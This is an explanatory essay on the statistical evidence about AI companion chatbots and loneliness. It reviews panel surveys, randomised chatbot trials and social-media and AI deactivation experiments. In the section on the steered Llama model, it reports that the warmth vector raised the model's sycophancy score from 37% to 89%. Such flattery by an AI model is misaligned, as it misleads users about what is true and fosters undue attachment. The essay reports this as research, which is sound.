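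Readers can easily misinterpret the two directions when the coefficients are in different units. In *Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being*, a later study of adults, an extra hour of social media a day predicted life satisfaction only 0.002 points lower a year later. One extra point of life satisfaction predicted 7 minutes 37 seconds (0.127 hours) less social media a day. The paper reports that the second association was significantly stronger. But the first coefficient is in satisfaction points per hour and the second is in hours per satisfaction point, so which is larger depends on the unit of time. If researchers measured use as a fraction of the day, the first would be about 0.05 and the second about 0.005. To compare directions, researchers should first put both variables in standard deviations.

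Within-person models ruled out a common argument in the screen-time dispute, though they did not settle it. Researchers could no longer treat a difference between heavy and light users as evidence of what would happen if a particular teenager used social media more.

### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn applied this approach to AI companions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Each time, they asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for example to talk regularly, seek companionship or get advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at each survey.

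The direction of the results depended on how they measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did it predict more chatbot use later? | Did more chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes, more isolation |
| Social connection (a broader scale) | Yes, when connection was low | No significant change |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by suggesting that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use is unlikely to change it much. That is plausible, but the difference between the measures could also be chance, because one association can be statistically significant and another not, even when they are almost the same size.

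The single question is also likely to contain more error than the broader scale. In a model that doesn't separate out stable differences between people, that error would leave more of the false association in the results, as in the calculation with January loneliness. Folk and Dunn had enough surveys to separate out these differences, and they describe their results as increases in use and isolation. But a change in someone's life could still have affected both.

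They asked about several such changes, including moving house, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people felt less socially connected four months after a break-up but did not use chatbots more. This counts against break-ups as the explanation, at least over that interval. Surveys this far apart would miss someone like Nadia, who turned to a companion within days and had recovered by the next survey.

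Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and similar in both directions. He cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots. He and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory, so the findings need to be tested again on a new sample, with a plan registered in advance. The results are still the best observational evidence on whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first, because few other companion studies have surveyed people more than twice over so long a period.

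### Two surveys of Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for about as long, but surveyed them only twice. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, 439 took the second. The paper's subtitle states that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being", but the results are less direct than this suggests.

| Type of use | Direct path from use at the first survey to later wellbeing | Indirect path through use at the second survey |
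|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06) | −0.03 (−0.07 to −0.00) |
| Companionship, stated purpose | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.00) |
| Companionship, own description | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) | −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.00) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) | −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.00) |

*In SD units, with 95% confidence intervals.*

None of the direct paths is statistically significant. The indirect path for intensity comes from multiplying two associations. People who used Character.AI one SD more intensely at the first survey used it 0.42 SD more intensely at the second, and each SD of use at the second survey went with 0.08 SD lower wellbeing:

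0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

The direct path leaves out any harm that comes from continuing to use the companion, so a nonsignificant direct path doesn't show that early use was harmless. The direct and indirect paths add up to about −0.06. But the indirect path is the product of two associations, and the second is between use and wellbeing measured in the same survey. If people used Character.AI more because they felt worse that month, the indirect path would be negative even if the companion had no effect.

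To address this timing, Zhang and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis that simulated people's chatbot use between the surveys by blending their answers from the first and second. The association with later wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. We would also expect this weakening if current unhappiness drove current use.

The evidence that companions replace time with people has the same weakness, because it also comes only from the second survey. Zhang and colleagues also could not separate changes within a person from stable differences between people, because they had only two surveys.

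### Who drops out

About 63% of the people in the first Character.AI survey did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. People who used Character.AI more intensely at the start were less likely to return (about 37% lower odds per standard deviation), as were people with higher wellbeing (about 27% lower odds per standard deviation).

Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 in the second. Part of this drop arises because happier people were more likely to leave the study, so a fair comparison uses both answers from the people who returned.

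Adjusting for answers to the first survey helps with this kind of dropout, but not when people leave because of something that happens after that survey. Suppose that at the time of the second survey there are 200 heavy users and 200 light users, and half of each are doing well, so use is unrelated to wellbeing. Half of the people in each group respond, except that only 20 of the 100 heavy users who are doing well do so. Among those who respond, 29% of heavy users are doing well, compared with 50% of light users, so heavy use looks harmful only because of who is missing.

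Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on that chance to the model. To work well, the correction needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with their wellbeing. They used the number of tasks people had previously completed on the recruitment website. This predicted who returned, but someone who completes hundreds of online tasks may be short of money or spend more time at home, either of which could affect wellbeing.

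Participants also dropped out of Folk and Dunn's study. Of the 2,149 who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four and 466 answered three. Researchers should report how those who left differed from those who stayed, and show how the result changes under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people. To limit dropout, they can also pay more for later surveys and keep a second way to contact participants.

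### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No method in this section can rule out a confounder that nobody measured. A *sensitivity analysis* for confounding works out how strong one would have to be to explain the result. Take the estimate that Character.AI users with one SD more intense use had wellbeing 0.08 SD lower at the same survey. Let *r*₁ be the hidden confounder's correlation with use, and *r*₂ its correlation with wellbeing, among people who are alike on everything in the model (and, for *r*₂, on use as well). The false part of the estimate has a size of about

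0.74 × *r*₁ × *r*₂ ÷ √(1 − *r*₁²)

The 0.74 comes from the published results. It is the spread in wellbeing that the model leaves unexplained, divided by the spread in use that it leaves unexplained. If the confounder goes with more use and lower wellbeing, removing its influence gives:

| Size of both correlations | False part of the estimate | What remains of −0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
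| 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| 0.30 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.32 | −0.08 | 0 |

A confounder would have to be fairly strong to explain the whole estimate, since the model already accounts for people's wellbeing a year earlier. But correlations of only about 0.11 would make the estimate statistically insignificant. A recent job loss, illness or break-up could plausibly be that strong, as could several weaker confounders combined. The calculation also doesn't cover the possibility that low wellbeing caused the heavier use.

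Whether correlations of 0.11 or 0.32 are plausible depends on users' other circumstances, so researchers should measure the most likely confounders and report how strongly each is related to use and wellbeing. If the strongest measured confounder has correlations of 0.10, a hidden one with correlations of 0.32 would have correlations more than three times as large. Readers can do a similar calculation for most published studies, using the coefficient, its standard error and the number of participants.

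## Experiments that give people a companion

Random assignment guards against hidden confounders only in comparisons between the groups it created. Researchers running companion trials usually also report other results, such as differences between heavy and light users, which self-selection can distort as easily as it distorts survey results.

### Counting people as assigned

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 adults to talk to a companion every evening for a month and another 100 to continue as usual. The companion has no effect on anyone. In the companion group, 60 people keep chatting and 40 quit in the first week. People whose lives are going well find it easier to stick to a routine, so the 60 finish with an average loneliness score of 45 and the 40 with 55. The control group averages 49.

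Comparing only the 60 with the control group would suggest that the companion made people 4 points less lonely. The control group also contains people who would have given up, but nobody can pick them out. The *intention-to-treat effect* avoids the problem by comparing everyone as assigned, whatever they then did:

(0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 55) − 49 = 0

When a companion has an effect, the intention-to-treat effect is usually smaller than the effect of using it. If the chats had made the 60 people who kept them up 5 points less lonely and done nothing for the other 40, the intention-to-treat effect would be a 3-point reduction. Dividing this by the share who kept up the chats (3 ÷ 0.6) gives the 5-point effect, provided that assignment to the companion group affected loneliness only through the chats and that nobody in the control group used a companion. A university deciding whether to offer students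 an app needs the 3-point figure, since some students will ignore the offer.

Researchers can properly calculate the effect of giving people a companion only if they keep surveying those who stop chatting. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the main analysis covered only people who completed all seven days. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with the other participants included.

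### Nine kinds of conversation with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT with three kinds of topic. Participants either typed, spoke to a neutral voice with a professional manner, or spoke to an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Some chose their own topics, some received a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day.

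Because all nine groups used ChatGPT, the random assignment can show only how the effects of these kinds of conversation differ.

Fang and colleagues reported two versions of their results. The first, from March 2025, adjusts for the minutes each person spent with the chatbot. The main models in the October 2025 revision adjust for starting scores, age and gender, but not for minutes.

| Comparison | Outcome | March 2025 | October 2025 |
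|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | Loneliness | −0.04 (p = 0.005) | No significant effect |
| Engaging voice against text | Loneliness | −0.03 (p = 0.02) | No significant effect |
| Engaging voice against text | Emotional dependence | −0.11 (p < 0.0001) | No significant effect |
| Personal against open-ended topics | Loneliness | +0.03 (p = 0.02) | No significant effect |
| Personal against open-ended topics | Emotional dependence | −0.06 (p = 0.004) | −0.09 (p = 0.05) |
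| Personal against open-ended topics | Problematic use | −0.03 (p = 0.0007) | −0.04 (p = 0.04) |

*Regression coefficients. Negative numbers mean less loneliness, dependence or problematic use.*

According to the March abstract, voice chatbots were initially beneficial compared with text, and personal topics slightly increased loneliness. The new abstract, now on MIT's page for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. Anyone citing the trial should check which version they have. 404 Media still quoted the March wording in its article on the student trial by Li and colleagues.

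The new abstract leaves out the two small differences in the last two rows of the table, but they are weak evidence. The trial compared two voices with text, and two kinds of topic with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes, which makes 16 tests. If the conditions had no effects, we would still expect an average of 0.8 tests to produce a p-value below 0.05. The result for dependence is weaker still because Fang and colleagues took its "initial" measurement a week into the trial.

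Even the March differences in loneliness were tiny. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so a coefficient of 0.04 is about 0.05 SD if it is in questionnaire points, or 0.04 SD if it is already standardised.

### How adjusting for minutes can create a difference

Adjusting for minutes can create a difference between groups that don't differ, even though it seems fair because people in the voice groups talked for longer. Minutes are a *post-assignment variable*, which means they are measured after random assignment and the assignment may have changed them.

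Suppose half the people in a trial score 40 for loneliness and half score 60, and nothing in the trial changes their scores. Suppose also that the lonelier people talk to the chatbot two minutes longer than the others, and that using voice instead of text makes everyone talk two minutes longer.

| | Text group | Voice group |
|---|---|---|
| Less lonely half (score 40) | 3 minutes a day | 5 minutes a day |
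| Lonelier half (score 60) | 5 minutes a day | 7 minutes a day |
| Average loneliness | 50 | 50 |

The groups are equally lonely, which is the correct result. Adjusting for minutes, however, compares people who talked for equally long. At five minutes a day, the text users all score 60 and the voice users all score 40. Voice therefore appears to reduce loneliness by 20 points, but only because the adjustment compares lonely people who got the less engaging product with less lonely people who got the more engaging one.

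More generally, with a straight-line model,

adjusted difference = unadjusted difference − (loneliness per extra minute × extra minutes)

which here is 0 − (10 × 2) = −20.

The March results fit this pattern. People in the two voice groups talked for 1.2 and 1.8 minutes a day longer than the text group. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, so adjusting for minutes would make voice look better than it was. People with personal topics talked for less time than those with open-ended ones (5.1 minutes against 6.0), so the same adjustment would make personal topics look worse. That could produce the apparent increase in loneliness, and it would also explain why the coefficient for dependence was closer to zero in March (−0.06) than in October (−0.09).

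Something besides the adjustment probably changed too. The 95% confidence intervals for the two personal-topic results in the October text are about twice as wide as the March p-values imply, and removing one control variable would rarely widen them that much.

The March paper also reported that the benefits of voice faded among the people who used it most, especially with the neutral voice. This comparison has the same weakness, because it groups people by how much they chose to talk after learning which chatbot they had. To find out whether voice is better than text at equal use, researchers would have to assign minutes of use as well as the type of chatbot.

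### Heavy use inside a randomised trial

People who used ChatGPT more did worse, whichever group they were in, and this is the result that remained after the revision. In the March version, more daily use was associated with more loneliness (0.03), less socialising (−0.05), more emotional dependence (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04).

Fang and colleagues asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and some people chose to use it much more. The association with heavier use is therefore observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial, and it has all the problems of the surveys in the previous section. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of people concluding that more use will necessarily cause harm.

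The same kind of analysis gave the opposite result in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment. People who sent the companion more messages had a larger drop in loneliness (p = 0.046), while message length made no detectable difference. This isn't evidence that heavy use helps, either, because people who are enjoying a conversation may both write more and rate themselves less lonely afterwards.

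The voice conditions provide a rough test of whether more use causes harm, because random assignment to the engaging voice increased use by 42%. If the extra minutes did serious harm, that group should have ended up worse off than the text group, but Fang and colleagues detected no such difference. However, the increase was under two minutes a day, and the voice changed other things too. A trial that assigned people to 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day would test the effect of time spent much better.

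### Setting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues instead varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. They defined a relationship-seeking model as one that jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims to have had experiences, and shows a growing interest in the user.

Researchers usually change a chatbot's manner by giving it written instructions, but users can talk it out of them. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the calculations inside Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. Such a model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking closeness and one avoiding it, they trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that shifts the model towards the first kind of reply. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

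steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers set λ, which controlled the model's warmth, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Negative values made the model cold and formal, zero left its manner unchanged, and positive values made it warm. In simulated conversations where the user told the model to change its manner, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points. A separate study with 297 people confirmed that participants perceived the differences in warmth and that the model remained coherent.

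The vector also made the model more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on tests of this tendency rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned how warm the model was, whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation finished the study, and dropout did not detectably differ between conditions.

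Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for AI companionship in future all peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers would have missed this peak if they had tested only the two extremes. Its location matters because chatbots are getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39), not far below the level at which attachment peaked.

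### Less enjoyment and more attachment

People found the warm models more engaging at first, but this advantage shrank over the month. Only about half of the decline came from people tiring of warmth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. People never rated the warm models as detectably more helpful.

People assigned to warm models nevertheless became more attached. On 100-point scales, they felt 10 points more understood by the AI than people assigned to cold models, were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and were 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In a second trial, where people had only one session, warmth had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

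These are differences between randomly assigned groups. The rise in sadness over the month is harder to attribute to the AI, because it happened in every group and participants also lost a paid daily task when the study ended. Random assignment supports the narrower finding that sadness rose faster with warmer models, by 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ, though this is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

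Besides using questionnaires, Kirk and colleagues observed what participants did at the end of the study. Participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately warm models but was also raised for the coldest one, so warm and cold models didn't differ detectably on average. A goodbye may not always express affection. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

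Some people will say goodbye to any chatbot out of politeness, so the researchers compared the 44% who did so after a month with people who had used the AI only once. The paper describes participants as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but this is based on an odds ratio of 2.02. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. For 44%, the odds are 0.79, and half of that is 0.39, which corresponds to about 28% of people. A rise from 28% to 44% makes a goodbye about 1.6 times as likely, which is still a clear difference. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

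### What happened to emotional and social health

That weakness matters more for the health results. The single-session trial had 1,506 participants, who returned for a survey a month later. Together the two trials had 3,534 people, but only some comparisons between them are randomised.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference in SD (95% interval) | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm against cold models | Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | Yes |
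| Warm against cold models | Social health | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Yes |
| A month of personal topics against a month of policy | Emotional health | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | Yes |
| A month of personal topics against one session | Emotional health | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.07) | No |
| A month of policy against one session | Emotional health | 0.09 | No |

*Positive numbers mean better health. The last row has no interval because the published one, 0.08 to 0.25, is too lopsided around 0.09 to be right and looks like a misprint.*

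The first two rows are strong evidence that a month with a warm model affects the average person's health about as much as a month with a cold one. The intervals exclude differences larger than 0.1 SD in either direction. Memory made no detectable difference either, although participants clearly noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without.

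Everyone in the month-long trial talked to a chatbot, so these results don't show how using the AI compares with not using it. The conclusion that a month of personal conversations brought no benefit depends on a comparison with the single-session trial. Kirk and colleagues drew both samples from the same pool and adjusted for starting health. But people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for one session, and they also had a paid routine for four weeks, which the others didn't.

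People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly worse off emotionally than people who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this is a missed benefit rather than direct harm, since the policy group did better than the single-session group and the personal group did about the same. But if the month-long participants would have been 0.09 SD better off than the single-session group anyway, then talking about policy had no effect, and talking about personal matters lowered emotional health by about 0.08 SD. The randomised comparison between the personal and policy groups fits both explanations. Recruiting everyone for the same month and then randomly choosing who chats once and who chats daily would have distinguished them.

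### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a real companion app, or play word games on a phone or computer for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The word games were an active control that took as much time as the chats. Both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week, so the intention-to-treat effect should be close to the effect of doing the task.

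After three weeks, the Replika group did not differ detectably from the word-game group in loneliness or social health, which includes feeling that you belong in your community. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14. The chats may have made people want more human contact or left them less satisfied, or the result may be due to chance. With 183 people in two groups, the trial could have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on loneliness in either direction.

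Guingrich and Graziano put more emphasis on results within the Replika group. People who wanted more company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. In the abstract, they describe this as a "key mechanism" by which chatbots affect social life. But they randomly assigned only who used Replika, and how humanlike it seemed was left to vary from person to person, so people with vivid imaginations, or people who tend to give high ratings, could produce the same pattern.

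Here too, "greater impact" can mean help or harm. Participants rated the effect on their relationships on a 7-point scale from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers measured impact as the distance from 4. Someone who answered 7 because Replika had helped their marriage and someone who answered 1 because it had damaged theirs would both score 3.

### Assigned use and wanted use

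In all three trials, people talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. Nadia opens her companion when she has had a bad day and closes it when she has had enough, but a participant with a daily quota talks to it on good days and bad ones, sometimes about a topic from a list. The quota could hide benefits that depend on having someone to talk to at the right moment. The trials could also miss harm that comes from spending less time with friends. Kirk and colleagues, like Guingrich and Graziano, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, so some of the time participants spent with the chatbot probably replaced other paid tasks.

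A better approach would be to recruit people who already want a companion and randomly choose who gets access first. Those with access could use it as they liked, and the intention-to-treat effect would be the effect of giving a companion to people who want one. The control group would have the usual problems of a waiting list unless the researchers gave it something else worthwhile to do.

Participants also used the companions for only five or ten minutes a day over three or four weeks, or between about two and four hours in total. Some users of companion apps may spend that long in a weekend. There would have been little time for harm to build up as friends gradually stopped calling, or for participants to benefit from gaining confidence in conversation.

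Most participants weren't especially lonely. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants started with an average loneliness score of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, about half had full-time jobs, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. Kirk and colleagues chose a sample to represent British adults in age, gender and race. That is sensible for estimating a population average, but the sample includes too few people in serious distress to affect the average much.

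Longer trials with distressed people are possible. ReachMD describes a trial in *JAMA Network Open* that randomly assigned 995 university students with psychological distress to a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks, and followed them up three months later. Students in the AI group had lower anxiety at 12 weeks than those in group therapy. However, the platform was a treatment designed to relieve anxiety, and an app designed to be a friend may affect people quite differently.

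The research chatbots also differed from those people use at home. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading models even when Kirk and colleagues tested it. Their participants also had a button for reporting harm and received weekly information about the topics they discussed. These protections are right for a study, but they may make the results more reassuring than they should be. Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT with altered instructions, and Guingrich and Graziano used Replika as sold, so their results are closer to ordinary use in this respect.

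Finally, trials like these can't test how a companion affects an established user like Nadia, because assigning her to use one wouldn't change what she already does.

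## Evidence from taking the companion away

Researchers can study established users like Nadia through a deactivation trial. They randomly choose some users to give up the product for a set time and compare them with users who keep it. Such trials will become more necessary as people who have never used AI get harder to find.

### Why stopping is not starting in reverse

Suppose Nadia scores 50 for loneliness with her companion and would score 46 if she had never installed it. The companion has made her 4 points lonelier, but deleting it won't immediately make her 4 points less lonely:

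| Time since deleting the app | Loneliness after deleting | Loneliness if she had kept it | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 56 | 50 | +6 |
| 2 weeks | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| 6 months | 47 | 50 | −3 |

A user who loses her companion may at first miss it and have nothing to do in the evenings. If her friends have got used to her being busy, they may take months to invite her out again, and some may never do so. A three-day trial would then suggest that the companion was good for her, while a six-month trial, long enough for some invitations to resume, would suggest that it was bad.

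Early results can also mislead in the other direction. Giving something up can feel like a fresh start, which may lift people's mood for a week or two and then wear off.

Distress after someone stops using an AI companion is hard to interpret, because people feel bad about losing something good as well as something harmful that they depend on.

### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

The best-developed deactivation trials come from research on social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They then randomly assigned the 61% who would do it for less than $102 either to deactivate for $102 or to keep their accounts active. Over 90% of the deactivation group complied, and fewer than 2%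 of participants missed the final survey.

Deactivating Facebook improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD. It freed an hour a day, and people said they spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and used other online services less. About 80% agreed that deactivation had been good for them. Several weeks after the trial, the deactivation group reported using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group. But most of them still wanted a fairly large payment to stay off Facebook for another four weeks.

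Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of participants $150 to deactivate for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who gave up Facebook for the longer period (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.09). The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD (about 0.01 to 0.07), but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes in the wider study.

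Software on some participants' phones tracked how much of the freed time went to other apps. People who gave up Instagram spent all of that time on other apps, and people who gave up Facebook spent about three quarters of it on them. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with other apps, not with life away from the phone. The 2018 participants described a bigger shift to offline activities, but that evidence was self-reported.

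The larger trial also let the researchers check observational methods against an experimental result. They analysed the same data as if there had been no random assignment, both by comparing different people and by comparing each person with themselves over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a good reason to be cautious about even well-designed companion surveys.

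### The dispute over pooled experiments

Smaller trials of giving up social media have produced very mixed results, so several teams have pooled them. In 2024, the psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found that using less social media had an average benefit of 0.088 SD (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). He concluded that the experiments undermined claims that cutting back would improve adolescents' mental health.

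In After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024), Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed studies of different questions. Some participants had looked at social media in a laboratory for a few minutes, while others had cut back for a month. Haidt and Rausch also expected heavy users to feel worse for the first few days after cutting back because of withdrawal. In their reanalysis of Ferguson's data, people who cut back for less than a week did worse by 0.17 SD, and people who cut back for at least two weeks did better by 0.16 SD.

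In the third part of the After Babel series, David Stein showed that changing one estimate could alter Ferguson's result. The estimate came from a laboratory study that compared half an hour on social media with half an hour alone in a room doing nothing. Ferguson had counted the study as strong evidence in favour of social media because people disliked the empty room even more. When Stein replaced that estimate with the change in mood among the social media users, the pooled confidence interval moved just above zero (0.002 to 0.210). Ferguson acknowledged errors in some sample sizes and said he would correct them.

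But Jané (2024), in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, objected to the reanalysis too. Its two-week cutoff for dividing the trials was arbitrary, and changing it from "two weeks or more" to "more than two weeks" roughly halved the benefit. Jané made the same complaint about *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, 2025), which divided the trials at one week and used Ferguson's faulty numbers.

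Three later teams collected the trials again, in *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025); *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), whose results PsyPost summarises; and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 preprint.

| Analysis | Benefit of less social media, in SD (95% interval) | Did longer breaks help more? |
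|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, 27 studies | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | Not tested |
| Thrul and colleagues, 20 of the same studies | −0.18 under a week, 0.16 for a week or longer | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues, 32 articles | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) | Not consistently |
| *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* | No significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction | No |
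| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, 35 studies | Depression 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32), anxiety 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34) | Yes, for depression |

Most of these averages are above zero, so by 2026 the dispute is mainly about how to interpret a benefit of that size. Burnell and colleagues describe their result as "only weak support" for restricting social media. Haidt and Rausch's chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) cites a pooled analysis with the same numbers of trials, participants and estimates, but treats it as evidence that cutting back consistently improves mental health. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* suggests that the two sides are addressing different questions, one about whether social media measurably changes teenagers' average mental health and the other about whether it is safe for them.

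The trials can't answer either question for teenagers, because everyone studied in the 32 articles Burnell and colleagues pooled was a college student or an adult. The pooled benefits are also several times larger than those in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram trial. The participants and outcomes differed, which may explain some of the gap, but small trials with weak results are less likely to be published, which would inflate the averages.

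The argument about withdrawal remains open because it depends on comparing different trials. Month-long and three-day trials may also differ in who joins and what the researchers measure. It would be better to survey the same people after three days, two weeks and three months without the companion. Anyone planning to take companions away from users should plan these surveys from the start.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

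Dora Zhao and colleagues applied the deactivation design to AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

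A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal ChatGPT use on a phone. It could not detect other assistants on a phone, so the researchers relied on people to report that use themselves. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had complied fully. The main analysis compared people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied.

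| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group, in SD | Uncorrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of people interacted with, daily reports | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, daily reports | +0.13 | 0.077 |
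| Time spent working, daily reports | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Emotional state, two weeks after the trial | +0.08 | 0.294 |

People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and socialised more. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in loneliness during the trial is about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the effect could be trivial or about as large as the pooled estimates for social media. The abstract says that deactivation significantly increased time spent socialising, but the average difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The gap between them did grow significantly from day to day.

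Zhao and colleagues detected no change in emotional state or general wellbeing during the trial or afterwards, but this doesn't rule out a small improvement. At the follow-up, the interval for emotional state runs from about 0.07 SD worse to 0.22 SD better, which includes the 0.06 SD improvement from giving up Facebook.

Participants' accounts suggest how giving up a work tool could affect loneliness. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. About 8% of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people like this, while 42% described little or no change in their social lives. People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but how much they used it each day made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that AI gradually replaces small exchanges with other people. But long-standing users also differ from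 newer ones in other ways, since nobody randomly assigned how long they had been using ChatGPT.

This trial tested the removal of a general-purpose assistant, not a companion. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Taking a companion away from Nadia would remove someone to confide in as well as a source of recipes. That might send her back to her friends or leave her with nobody to talk to at midnight, and we can't tell which from this trial.

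### Who dropped out

One in five participants did not complete the final survey. About 86% of the two-week group completed it, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group was due to receive an $80 bonus. By the follow-up, 233 people (76%) remained in the two-week group and 209 (66%) in the one-day group.

We can estimate how much this matters. If the one-day group had also responded at a rate of 76%, the follow-up would have included about 34 more of its members. They would have made up 14% of that group's respondents. For their absence to explain the whole 0.16 SD difference in loneliness, they would have to be less lonely than the other respondents by

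0.16 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 1.1 SD

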